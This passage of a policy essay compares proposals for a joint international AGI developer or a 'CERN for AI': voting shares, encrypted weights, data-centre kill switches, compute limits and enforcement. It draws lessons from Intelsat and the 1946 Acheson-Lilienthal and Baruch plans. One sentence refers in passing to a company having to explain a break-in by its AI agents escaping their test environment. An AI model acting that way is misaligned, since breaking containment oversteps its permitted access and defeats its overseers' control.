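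- It would put safety before capability. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds. They would move on to stronger models only after proving these safe, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough.
- It would be one of the most secure places on Earth, cut off from the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for leaking secrets, and agree not to do similar work after they left.
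- It would be collective. Any state could join, and members would share the benefits fairly.

The consortium would begin with narrow systems for science, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. All members could have the results, such as new medicines, because sharing knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose AI would come later, and the members would then have to divide much larger economic gains.

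Secrecy and openness conflict in this design. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a technique for getting more out of small models could make the largest ones far more dangerous if it leaked. They would therefore vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member states. Their compromise is to include many states in the ban but few people in the research. Many member states would then give up their own AI development for a project whose research they could not see.

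The proposal has no voting rule and does not name an owner for the weights. It also sets aside political feasibility, which is reasonable in a first sketch. But the hardest decision in the plan is whether a model is safe enough for the researchers to build a stronger one. If the United States and China both belonged, as Hausenloy and colleagues hope, the two governments might well disagree, and somebody would need the authority to decide.

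### Intelsat and its voting shares

Forethought took the voting rules in its design from Intelsat, a satellite company. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded in 1964 to own a global satellite system. The United States could have built the system alone, but it chose partners mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in the developing world, and a system imposed by one country would have undermined that.

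Members paid in capital and received a return on it, along with satellite service and free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose in 1962, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

Votes followed expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had the most traffic, and its negotiators also counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together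 had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

The terms were temporary. The Europeans accepted them in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate, and everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Under the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40% and COMSAT began to hand over management. Intelsat had already covered every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001.

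Forethought concludes from this that a dominant country may accept limits on a few important decisions if it controls the rest. It also concludes that negotiations go faster with a small group, and faster still if the parties leave the permanent terms for later.

### Forethought's project

In January 2026, Forethought proposed a project that copies much of this, under the working name "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought defines AGI more strictly than most, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes the most important chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier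 for China to join later.

Members would hold shares and vote according to them. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that joined later and very large companies could buy another 23%, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained forbidden models or attacked members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population.

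With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, what values the AI should follow, and whether to release a model or its weights. In the proposal's summary, these need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix includes only the two-thirds vote.

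This small discrepancy matters a lot. If six of the nine founders must agree, any four allies can block a decision. If only votes count, the United States needs about 15 percentage points more and can seek them from any other holders of voting shares. It might not need them at all if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted towards the total. The American share would then be 52 out of 77, or about 68%, and the United States could take major decisions alone too. A coalition that wanted the arrangement to restrain the United States would have to insist that six founders agree.

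Under Forethought's proposal, one or more existing companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the AI under contract, but the project would own it. Besides votes, the proposal includes two safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has produced AGI. First, half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Second, if the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders took part.

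The encryption would protect stored weights better than a model in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Chips have protected areas, but Brundage says a full-sized model does not fit into them. Protection would therefore depend mainly on the kill switches, but half of the machines would be in the United States, where American engineers and soldiers could reach them first.

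The Intelsat precedent is also weakest here. The allies could accept poor terms in 1964 because their bargaining position would improve with time. Forethought admits that the United States may be less willing to make such a bargain if its dominance in AI is going to grow. Under the draft treaty, the permanent terms could wait until five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes first. By then the United States would have held 52% of the votes throughout the period that Forethought considers most dangerous, and its partners might have nothing left to bargain with.

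Forethought acknowledges most of these limits. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while letting the United States "call the shots day to day". Forethought calls the work unfinished and does not currently plan to take it further.

### Brundage's coalition of companies and countries

Brundage builds his proposal around companies as much as governments, and he cares most about the order of the steps. His coalition would first design secure chips and data centres, then work out together how to make AI safe, then build systems far more capable than people, and finally distribute weaker versions around the world.

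Security comes first because a coalition that pooled its knowledge too early would make it easier to steal. Brundage wants security strong enough to resist the most capable states, the highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached even the third level. In the safety stage, companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and would agree on conditions for going further. Brundage also wants a public debate about how much risk is acceptable, for instance whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

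A coalition like this could start small. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with its intelligence partners and the main chip-making countries joining early. He hopes that every country will eventually join, and he thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long.

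He leaves the voting rules open but would require wider consent for more important decisions. For some of these, he suggests randomly choosing who decides, so that a country with a secret project could not use its vote to slow the coalition down. He also leaves open who would profit from the technology.

This gradual approach is easier to imagine than a treaty that creates a monopoly at once, but it gives up much of the benefit of a monopoly. During the first two stages, the companies would keep developing more capable models, and nothing in the plan would stop them from racing. If AI advances quickly, they could build dangerous systems before they have pooled anything except their work on security and safety.

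### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield compares his project to the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. The allies are divided into tiers, and those that pay more get earlier access and more of the technology. He chose the comparison partly because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks, and he acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

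The partners would be the United States, democratic allies in Europe and East Asia (including Taiwan), Canada, Australia and the leading Western companies. As a pilot, the project would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one large cluster and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, the project would repeat these steps with each new generation of chips, every year or two, and gradually absorb the private and national projects.

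Allies would probably have no votes. Belfield considers several voting systems, including one vote per country, and concludes that the United States would reject them all because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. It would instead consult its partners, who could complain or leave, and then decide. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its national security agencies.

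The allies' threat to leave is strong at the beginning, when the project needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but much weaker once they have paid and the trained model sits in an American data centre. Belfield himself mentions a discouraging precedent, the Manhattan Project. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to this wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. A written agreement on access would help, but Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are at least meant to give allies leverage if the United States broke it.

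| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought | Brundage | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs, ideally with the United States and China in the lead | Nine founding states; other states and large companies can buy in | Companies and states, at first the United States and close allies | The United States, democratic allies and Western companies |
| Votes | No rule | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States | Open; wider consent for bigger decisions | Probably none for allies |
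| Weights | No named owner | The project owns them; founders hold encrypted parts | No named owner; the coalition guards them | The partnership holds them and may license copies |
| Place of training | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Secure data centres, possibly at several sites | The United States |
| Outside developers | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval needed for training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Free below the frontier; status of rivals open | No ban, but last in line for the newest chips |
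| Benefits | Fair shares for all signatories | Profits by shareholding; cheap access for states in good standing | Access for the whole world; commercial terms open | Most for the United States; the rest by agreement |

### What members would receive

Most of these plans would give members something less than the model itself, although "one shared model" suggests that every member would have it. The plans combine three ways of sharing.

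The simplest way to share the model is to let members send queries to it while it stays in the project's data centres. Belfield prefers this where security matters most, because keeping the weights there protects them from theft. The project can also refuse dangerous requests. But it could cut off a member for political reasons, much as a US directive cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Members of a joint project would have some say in such a decision, though only an advisory one in Belfield's version. Members' own scientists would also find it hard to study the model's internal workings.

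A member with its own copy of the weights would be much more independent. It could run the model on its own computers, adapt it to local needs and keep using it if the project collapsed. Belfield suggests giving copies to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would then serve local users. He compares the project to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. The comparison illustrates the need for inspection but understates the risk. Nuclear fuel gets used up and cannot be copied, whereas one careless licensee could let the weights leak irreversibly. Inspectors would also have to make sure that licensees did not retrain the model to do dangerous things.

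Members could also receive only what the model produces, such as money or a new medicine. MAGIC would begin this way, and Forethought would give even states outside the project a share of the profits, as well as paid access to its models. This is the safest form of sharing, and it reaches countries that lack the data centres to run a model themselves, but it gives them the least control. A government that receives a dividend has to trust the project's accounts, and it can't direct the model towards a disease that matters at home but not to the larger members.

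Brundage would vary access according to how dangerous a model is. The coalition would use its most capable system on global problems, and people everywhere could send it a limited number of queries. Weaker versions would be available on easier terms, first remotely and then in secure data centres around the world. He would publish some of these outright, many of them "distilled" models, which are smaller and trained to imitate the large one. This seems the most sensible of the arrangements, because a country could own a useful model while the riskiest one stayed secured. It would not end the inequality between those who control the strongest model and those who have only a weaker copy, and that gap would matter more as the strongest model improved.

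Under Forethought's plan, a founder holding an encrypted part of the weights could help to block the model's release but could not run anything with that part alone.

### Who would stop everyone else

A sole developer needs somebody to stop all other developers, and each design gives the job to a different party.

Hausenloy and colleagues would leave enforcement of the limit to the member states. Each state would order the cloud companies on its territory to block training runs above the limit, and the states would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new domestic monitoring, because the companies already record how much computing their customers use. That would work for a start-up that rents its computers, but it would work badly for Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, which own the data centres and also build AI, and would have to report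 on themselves. They recognise that members would eventually have to track chips as well, and lower the limit as training became more efficient. They also allow for a separate auditing body, modelled on the IAEA, alongside the consortium.

In the Forethought plan, the project itself would regulate other developers. The plan's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. The project's members would also decide which countries were in good standing, and would shut the others out of trade in AI. One organisation would thus have the power to build the most advanced AI, license its competitors and punish those who competed without a licence, so a rejected applicant would have good reason to doubt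 that safety was the only motive.

Brundage doesn't name anyone with the power to stop a rival project. International law might or might not come to forbid frontier projects outside the coalition. In the meantime, member governments would watch for them with spies and surveillance, as they do already. He relies on the coalition's lead to make such projects harmless. But a rival far behind the coalition could still be dangerous if some absolute level of capability is enough for a catastrophe, for example by enabling someone to make a new biological weapon. Brundage says he can't rule this out.

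Belfield would rely on the companies and countries that make chips to sell the newest ones first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private developers could still train smaller models, build on the partnership's models or buy its chips second-hand once it had moved to the next generation. This approach avoids a legal ban, but it works only on buyers who depend on those suppliers. China would remain outside, and Belfield expects it to object, as it already does to the export controls.

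Of the four, only he proposes that a separate international agency could inspect the joint developer as well as others. The agency would oversee the partnership, the transfer of weights and the licensees. Other states could also monitor the partnership, under agreements like those of the Cold War, to reassure themselves that it was not preparing to use its AI against them. The partnership would have to show inspectors enough to convince the Chinese government without revealing how to build the model.

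## The case for a pooled laboratory without a monopoly

A more modest proposal is for states to pool money, chips and scientists in a laboratory for research that companies neglect. Unlike a joint developer, the laboratory would not need a way to keep rivals out, or at least behind. Everyone else could carry on building AI as before, and the laboratory would not inspect, license or punish anyone.

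The main argument for a pooled laboratory is that safety research is a public good. A method that makes AI more reliable helps everyone who uses AI, including people who paid nothing towards it, so no single company or government has enough reason to fund it. Ho and colleagues expect safety research to be underfunded for this reason. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts the industry's spending on safety at about 2% of its research budget in *RAISE the bar*. Any such figure depends on what counts as safety, since teaching a chatbot to follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concludes that an international body would study AI's risks better than a national or local one. He imagines a cycle in which researchers make recommendations and regulators put them into practice, then fund research into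 the problems that remain.

States could join without giving up much, because they could keep their own national projects and their companies could go on competing. For anyone who thinks that competition is the main danger, this is also the proposal's weakness.

### What people mean by "a CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first floated the idea publicly at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in the same city. Many people have since used the phrase for their own plans. The Simon Institute, also in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the label. A comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the memo in which the red-line campaigners set out their objections, lists four meanings from the catalogue:

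- a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories
- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to secure enough computing power for Europe to compete
- a joint project to build frontier models

The comment is a second-hand summary written with Claude, an AI model, so its categories may be less precise than the Simon Institute's own.

Even the last meaning covers very different plans. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility, supervised by a watchdog, for all frontier training. This is much closer to a sole developer than to a research centre. The form can also vary, and GCSP asks whether a CERN for AI should be one central facility, a network of existing institutes or simply a shared fund.

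RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the competing descriptions of such an organization into five concepts. RAND proposes using Porter's five forces, a tool that businesses use to judge whether a market is worth entering, to compare them. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of newcomers, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND expects the comparison to help show which concept would be most valuable and what obstacles it would face.

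The tool is easy to apply to the two kinds of laboratory described below. A laboratory that trained general-purpose models would face strong rivals, many substitutes and very few chip suppliers. A safety institute would have little competition, since hardly anyone sells safety research, but it would depend on developers for models to study. An unfavourable result would show where the laboratory might struggle, but governments could still decide that it was worth the money, because a public body does not have to make a profit.

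### A laboratory for safety research

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would look for better ways to evaluate models, train them to behave reliably and deploy them securely. Its computing power, engineers and prestige would attract researchers who might otherwise never work on safety. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, leading developers and civil society groups to start it, because perceptions of the risk vary around the world. Later it would need many more members so that developers elsewhere would recognise its findings. It would publish whatever helped with safety. Members could own its other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give states another reason to join.

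The Project would depend on companies for its models. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights illegally, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how to build something similar. Companies would therefore be reluctant to give researchers this access, and a leak could also spread a dangerous model. Chatham House, the British policy institute, also says that a CERN-like safety body would need privileged access to companies' models, under agreed controls.

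Ho and colleagues suggest admitting fewer members, dividing sensitive information among separate teams and reviewing results internally. These precautions would probably work, but they conflict with the Project's other aims. A project with few members has less authority abroad, and outside scientists cannot easily check research they are not allowed to see in full. The Project could avoid some of the difficulty by studying older models, whose secrets are less valuable. But some dangers may appear only in the newest models, and the Project would then discover them late.

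Governments could also cut off access for political reasons, as the US block on Britain's AI Security Institute showed. A joint institute with ten times the staff would have been equally unable to prevent it.

The other problem is recruiting researchers. Ho and colleagues worry that the Project would draw safety experts away from the companies building the most advanced systems. Experts who work beside a model's developers may understand it better, and the developers need people on site who can spot problems. Ho and colleagues propose letting company researchers hold a second post at the Project or advise it. This would help, although companies might not want employees who know their secrets to work part-time in a shared laboratory.

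How much harm the Project did would depend largely on whom it hired. Hiring mostly physicists and software engineers new to the subject would add to the world's safety researchers, whereas outbidding the companies for people already doing the work would mainly move them further from the models. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Project would be the best way to make AI safer.

### A European laboratory that trains its own models

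A laboratory that trains its own models does not have to ask a company for access, but it needs far more money. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, gives a detailed plan for one. The laboratory would study how models work and how to make them reliable, turn promising methods into cutting-edge systems, develop applications for problems such as climate change, and improve the underlying hardware.

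The laboratory does not have to lead the field immediately. The web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* says it should be able to advance the world's most capable systems "one day", while improving Europe's economy and security from the beginning. These aims could easily compete for the same chips. A politician defending the budget after two years will find it easier to point to a useful hospital system than to progress in understanding neural networks.

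The organisation would have two tracks. One would follow ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the internet's precursor, whose programme directors choose ambitious projects and fund outside teams to carry them out. ARPA-style agencies avoid hiring permanent researchers, which lets them change direction quickly. The other track would have permanent teams, who could exchange ideas easily and keep sensitive work in the building. The think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), suggested one central site for the staff and between one and five for the computers.

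Security would vary with the work and tighten as the models became more capable. Universities and companies could join the more open programmes, while the permanent teams guarded model weights and new algorithms against espionage. This seems sensible, but somebody would have to classify each project before its results were known. A training method developed openly on a small model might turn out to make the largest models much more powerful.

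Member countries would keep final control through a board of representatives. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its systems. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at different levels, with less access to sensitive technology. Petropoulos and colleagues propose setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership that the EU's founding treaties already allow.

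The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the laboratory's cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. It compares this to a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, though Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Most of the laboratory's funding would come from the EU, member countries and private partners. It would earn the rest by licensing technology, renting out computing power and running programmes that particular industries paid for.

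Private partners would join from the first day, because Europe often fails to turn research into products. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes that participating companies and countries become shareholders and receive data sets, research, and dividends from commercial models.

This would give companies a reason to invest, but it would also pull the laboratory towards work that sells. A better method for detecting hidden flaws might earn nothing, particularly if the laboratory gave it away. The mission board is supposed to guard against this, but it can only advise, and the governments that make the decisions would also expect dividends.

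### What the European Commission has planned

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has adopted the CERN comparison, but the Commission's announced plans are more scattered than the think tank's. In Paris in February 2025 she launched InvestAI, which includes very large AI data centres called gigafactories. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that the EU would contribute €20 billion towards a total of €200 billion from the EU, industry and other sources. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, told the outlet that the EU should make better use of EuroHPC, an existing partnership that runs public supercomputers across Europe.

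The scale would at least be new. The EU's older AI Factories programme, which gives start-ups and academics access to computers, caps investment in computing at €400 million per site. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in early 2025 that this sum would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

A laboratory needs more than computers, however. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, complains that none of the Commission's initiatives deserves comparison with CERN, because a real equivalent would have its own treaty, secure public funding and independence from industry. The Centre for Future Generations' plan also fails this standard, since it relies on private partners and avoids a new treaty.

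The Commission also has a research programme, RAISE, that supports the use of AI in science. It wants to expand RAISE from 2028, when the EU's next research budget begins, and add a "moonshot" on new kinds of AI. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, Commission official Liviu Stirbat described the aim as "going beyond large language models", towards systems based on physics or science, but few details were available.

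This strategy differs from the think tank's. A laboratory working on a new approach would not have to catch up with companies whose advantage lies in the old one. But if large language models remain the most capable systems, Europeans will learn little from the moonshot about the AI they use. The Centre for Future Generations has urged the Commission to work on general-purpose models as well, and to give RAISE a central hub connected to research networks.

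Europeans have argued about a central hub before. In 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed EDIRAS, a distributed institute for AI in science. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who helped found the confederation now called CAIRNE, wanted one central facility with supercomputers used only for AI. He told Science|Business that EDIRAS could too easily become a cheap rebranding of ineffective initiatives. Nicole Grobert, one of the advisers, replied that it would also involve heavy investment in new infrastructure. A Commission source thought member states would struggle to agree on a single location because AI is so sensitive. A network is easier to agree on, but sensitive work is harder to protect when it is spread over many sites.

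### How far the comparison with CERN goes

CERN's members pooled their money because none of them could afford its accelerators alone. Europe has a similar problem with AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations, no single European company or country can afford enough of the best chips.

But no company had a better accelerator than CERN's, and physicists had to go to Geneva for certain experiments. A European AI laboratory would start with less computing power than several companies already own. An accelerator can also produce new physics for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so governments would have to keep buying chips after they had built the laboratory.

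CERN's open publication is even harder to copy. A rival who reads its papers on particle physics gains neither a weapon nor a product, but AI research can provide both. Ho and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish safety findings and license its other inventions, but a single result may belong in both groups. If researchers discover how to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon, other developers should know about the flaw, but a description of it would also tell people how to exploit it. The laboratory would need rules for delaying or restricting publication, and CERN offers little guidance on writing them.

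The politics have also changed since CERN was founded. Most of its founders were Western Europeans who shared a discipline, and the Nobel laureates among them could enlist sympathetic diplomats. An article in CERN Courier argues that the world needs more organisations like CERN, but warns that their founders will have to overcome technological nationalism and the risk of capture by multinational companies. In AI, these companies also employ many of the scientists a joint laboratory would want to recruit.

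*All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert's response to the European blueprint, traces how long CERN took to create. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949, and eleven countries signed a first agreement a little over two years later. The founders needed almost four and a half years in all to negotiate and ratify the convention. This was quick for a treaty but would be slow for AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist four and a half years ago. A Joint Undertaking might be faster because its legal basis already exists, which is a good reason to prefer it even though it is less permanent than a treaty.

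### Would a late entrant make any difference?

The red-line campaigners expect a new public laboratory to trail the companies and change nothing, but Petropoulos and colleagues do not accept that Europe must stay behind. They point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that produced competitive models with relatively few resources, and argue that new training methods give latecomers a chance. DeepSeek's success shows that a follower can get close without the largest budget, but it is weaker evidence that a public institution with dozens of member governments could do the same. The think tank itself also argues that catching up becomes more expensive with every delay.

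A better reply is that the laboratory could be useful without having the best model. It could mainly produce safety methods for other developers to apply to stronger systems. A technique that reliably kept AI agents inside their test environment would interest any company that had recently had to explain a break-in by its agents. Companies would be much less interested in a technique that slowed their models or delayed a release, and the campaigners are right that more research would not change this. The laboratory would also have to show that a method developed on its own models worked on more capable ones.

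The laboratory could serve the public without a monopoly, or even the best model. A hospital may prefer a dependable model that nobody abroad can switch off to a slightly better one that might suddenly become unavailable, as two of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. But older frontier models soon become widely available anyway, so to justify its cost, the laboratory would have to offer something they lack, such as reliability that outsiders can check, support for neglected languages, or a guarantee of long-term service.

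The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries caught between the United States and China, to develop advanced AI together. It argues that this could give them a larger say in global AI governance, and that strong data protection and the rule of law would make them trusted suppliers. Ho and colleagues also suggest that a neutral coalition with advanced AI might ease a race between states, because countries that could rely on the coalition's technology would worry less about falling behind.

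This argument depends much more on catching up than the other two do. A country with a mediocre model of its own can refuse a very bad deal, but it cannot threaten to withhold anything that Washington or Beijing needs. The comment under the campaigners' memo mentions *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe pursues technological independence but fails to build leverage. The Netherlands already has more influence through its chipmaking machines than a second-rate European model would probably provide.

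Safety research would affect companies more if a body with legal powers used it. *Compute for Good*, a set of recommendations on Europe's public supercomputers, suggested giving the EU's AI Office its own computing fund for evaluating frontier systems, and using the AI Factories to test what a CERN for AI might look like. The office is part of the Commission, which already has enforcement powers under the AI Act, so a laboratory could supply the office with better tests without having to enforce the rules itself.

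## One agency with both jobs, or two linked bodies

A laboratory that only gives its tests to a regulator remains largely separate from it. Other plans bring the two much closer. The boldest would have one organisation build a dangerous technology and also police everyone else's use of it. The fullest case for such a merger dates from 1946 and concerns the atomic bomb.

In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how they first tried to make a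 system of inspection work. About seven weeks later, they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard. Historians call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces its philosophy largely to Oppenheimer.

### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

Building a power station takes much of the same work as building a bomb. A treaty could allow countries to run reactors and forbid them to make weapons, but a uranium reactor produces plutonium whatever its owner intends. Inspectors would have to decide whether a country was doing legal work for an illegal purpose.

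The consultants thought that inspectors would know too little to do this. Inspectors cannot search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, and an operator who discovers a new way to make bomb material will hide it. The agency would need to know as much as the people it watched and be at least as inventive, which the consultants thought it could manage only by doing its own research and development.

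Inspectors would also lack standing. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 of them to check the accounts, the instruments and staff of every rank. They would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent such checks by foreign officials as much as anyone else would. Every visit would imply that the host government might be lying, and sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector.

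They doubted that good scientists would want the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who joined Prohibition squads. This part of the argument now looks too pessimistic, since the IAEA has found capable inspectors even though it does not build reactors.

But the consultants worried most about rivalry. Countries that ran their own reactors and competed for uranium would suspect one another, and each would have a reason to cheat in case the others already had.

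The argument about knowledge applies to AI better than the others do. An inspectorate that counts chips could easily miss a new training method that needs a tenth as many chips. A laboratory that trains its own models might discover the method itself, or at least know that it was possible.

The consultants called inspection a vital part of any system, and looked for other measures that would make the inspectors' task small enough to manage.

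### The Atomic Development Authority

They proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and companies altogether. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also study atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of a new way to make a bomb.

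Countries and companies could do the rest under light supervision. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and build power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it unsuitable for bombs and then lease out. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from these safe power stations would require about another kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made their fuel, so the Authority, an international monopoly, would still produce roughly half of all atomic power.

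The monopoly would make violations much easier to recognise. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any mine run by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to find out whether its ore was for peaceful purposes. Barnard and colleagues accepted that a country might hide a single mine or plant, but they thought nobody could conceal the whole chain of work from the ore to the bomb.

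The Authority would still inspect, often in the course of other work. An engineer advising a national power station could see whether anyone had altered it, and a visiting scientist could be both a colleague and an inspector. The Authority could design its own plants to be easy to audit. It might even leave a uranium deposit in the ground if the ore would be too hard to track. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government to open the site.

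The consultants planned for the Authority's collapse as well. They did not think UN guards could defend a plant against its host country, so they wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the facilities on its territory would then gain no advantage, because other countries would have similar facilities. Few of the AI plans offer this protection. Belfield would put the whole joint project in the United States, and Forethought would put half of it there. Backup copies of a model in several countries would restore some balance, but they would also give thieves more places to steal it from.

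The clear danger signal comes from the monopoly, although the consultants presented all this as one argument for one agency. A separate inspectorate could enforce the same rule on a monopolist's behalf, while merging the two jobs without a monopoly would lose the signal. If companies could still train frontier models, an inspector who found a very large training run would have to ask what it was for and whether it followed the rules, just as the consultants feared with reactors. The merger itself adds knowledge and the chance to design the technology and its safeguards together.

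The plan also depended on uranium being indispensable and on rich deposits occurring in relatively few places. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if people could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron. Compute is the closest thing AI has to uranium, but control gets a little harder each year as training becomes cheaper.

Denatured fuel also has a rough counterpart in the weaker or more restricted models that a joint developer might license to members. The consultants knew that a determined country could reverse the denaturing, but they estimated that it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one diverted power station into a few bombs, which would give others time to react. A licensee would probably need far less time to strip the safeguards from a model, and the work would be much harder to detect.

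### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Presenting it on 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but changed the plan for enforcing its rules.

The consultants had concentrated on early warning. If a country began working towards a bomb, the others would find out in time to act, alone or together, and the report largely left them to decide how. Los Alamos describes this as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty itself to set out swift and certain punishments, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them.

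This change made sense, because a warning is of little use if the offender can block any response. But the Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the early UN, and Baruch was asking it to give up the veto, its main protection there, on the question that mattered most to its security.

The order of events caused as much trouble. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. The consultants had left this timetable open because they thought it affected whether states would accept the plan, but not whether the plan would work. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement.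 According to a forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the haggling lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

People still draw different lessons from this. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), were more suspicious of the supporters. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". The quotation is from their abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

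The two explanations are compatible. A government that expects its rival to refuse can safely offer to give up a great deal of sovereignty and still get credit for the offer. The Soviet Union was also asked to let foreign geologists survey its territory while the United States kept the world's only atomic bombs. A country behind in AI could easily see a similar offer as a plan to keep it behind.

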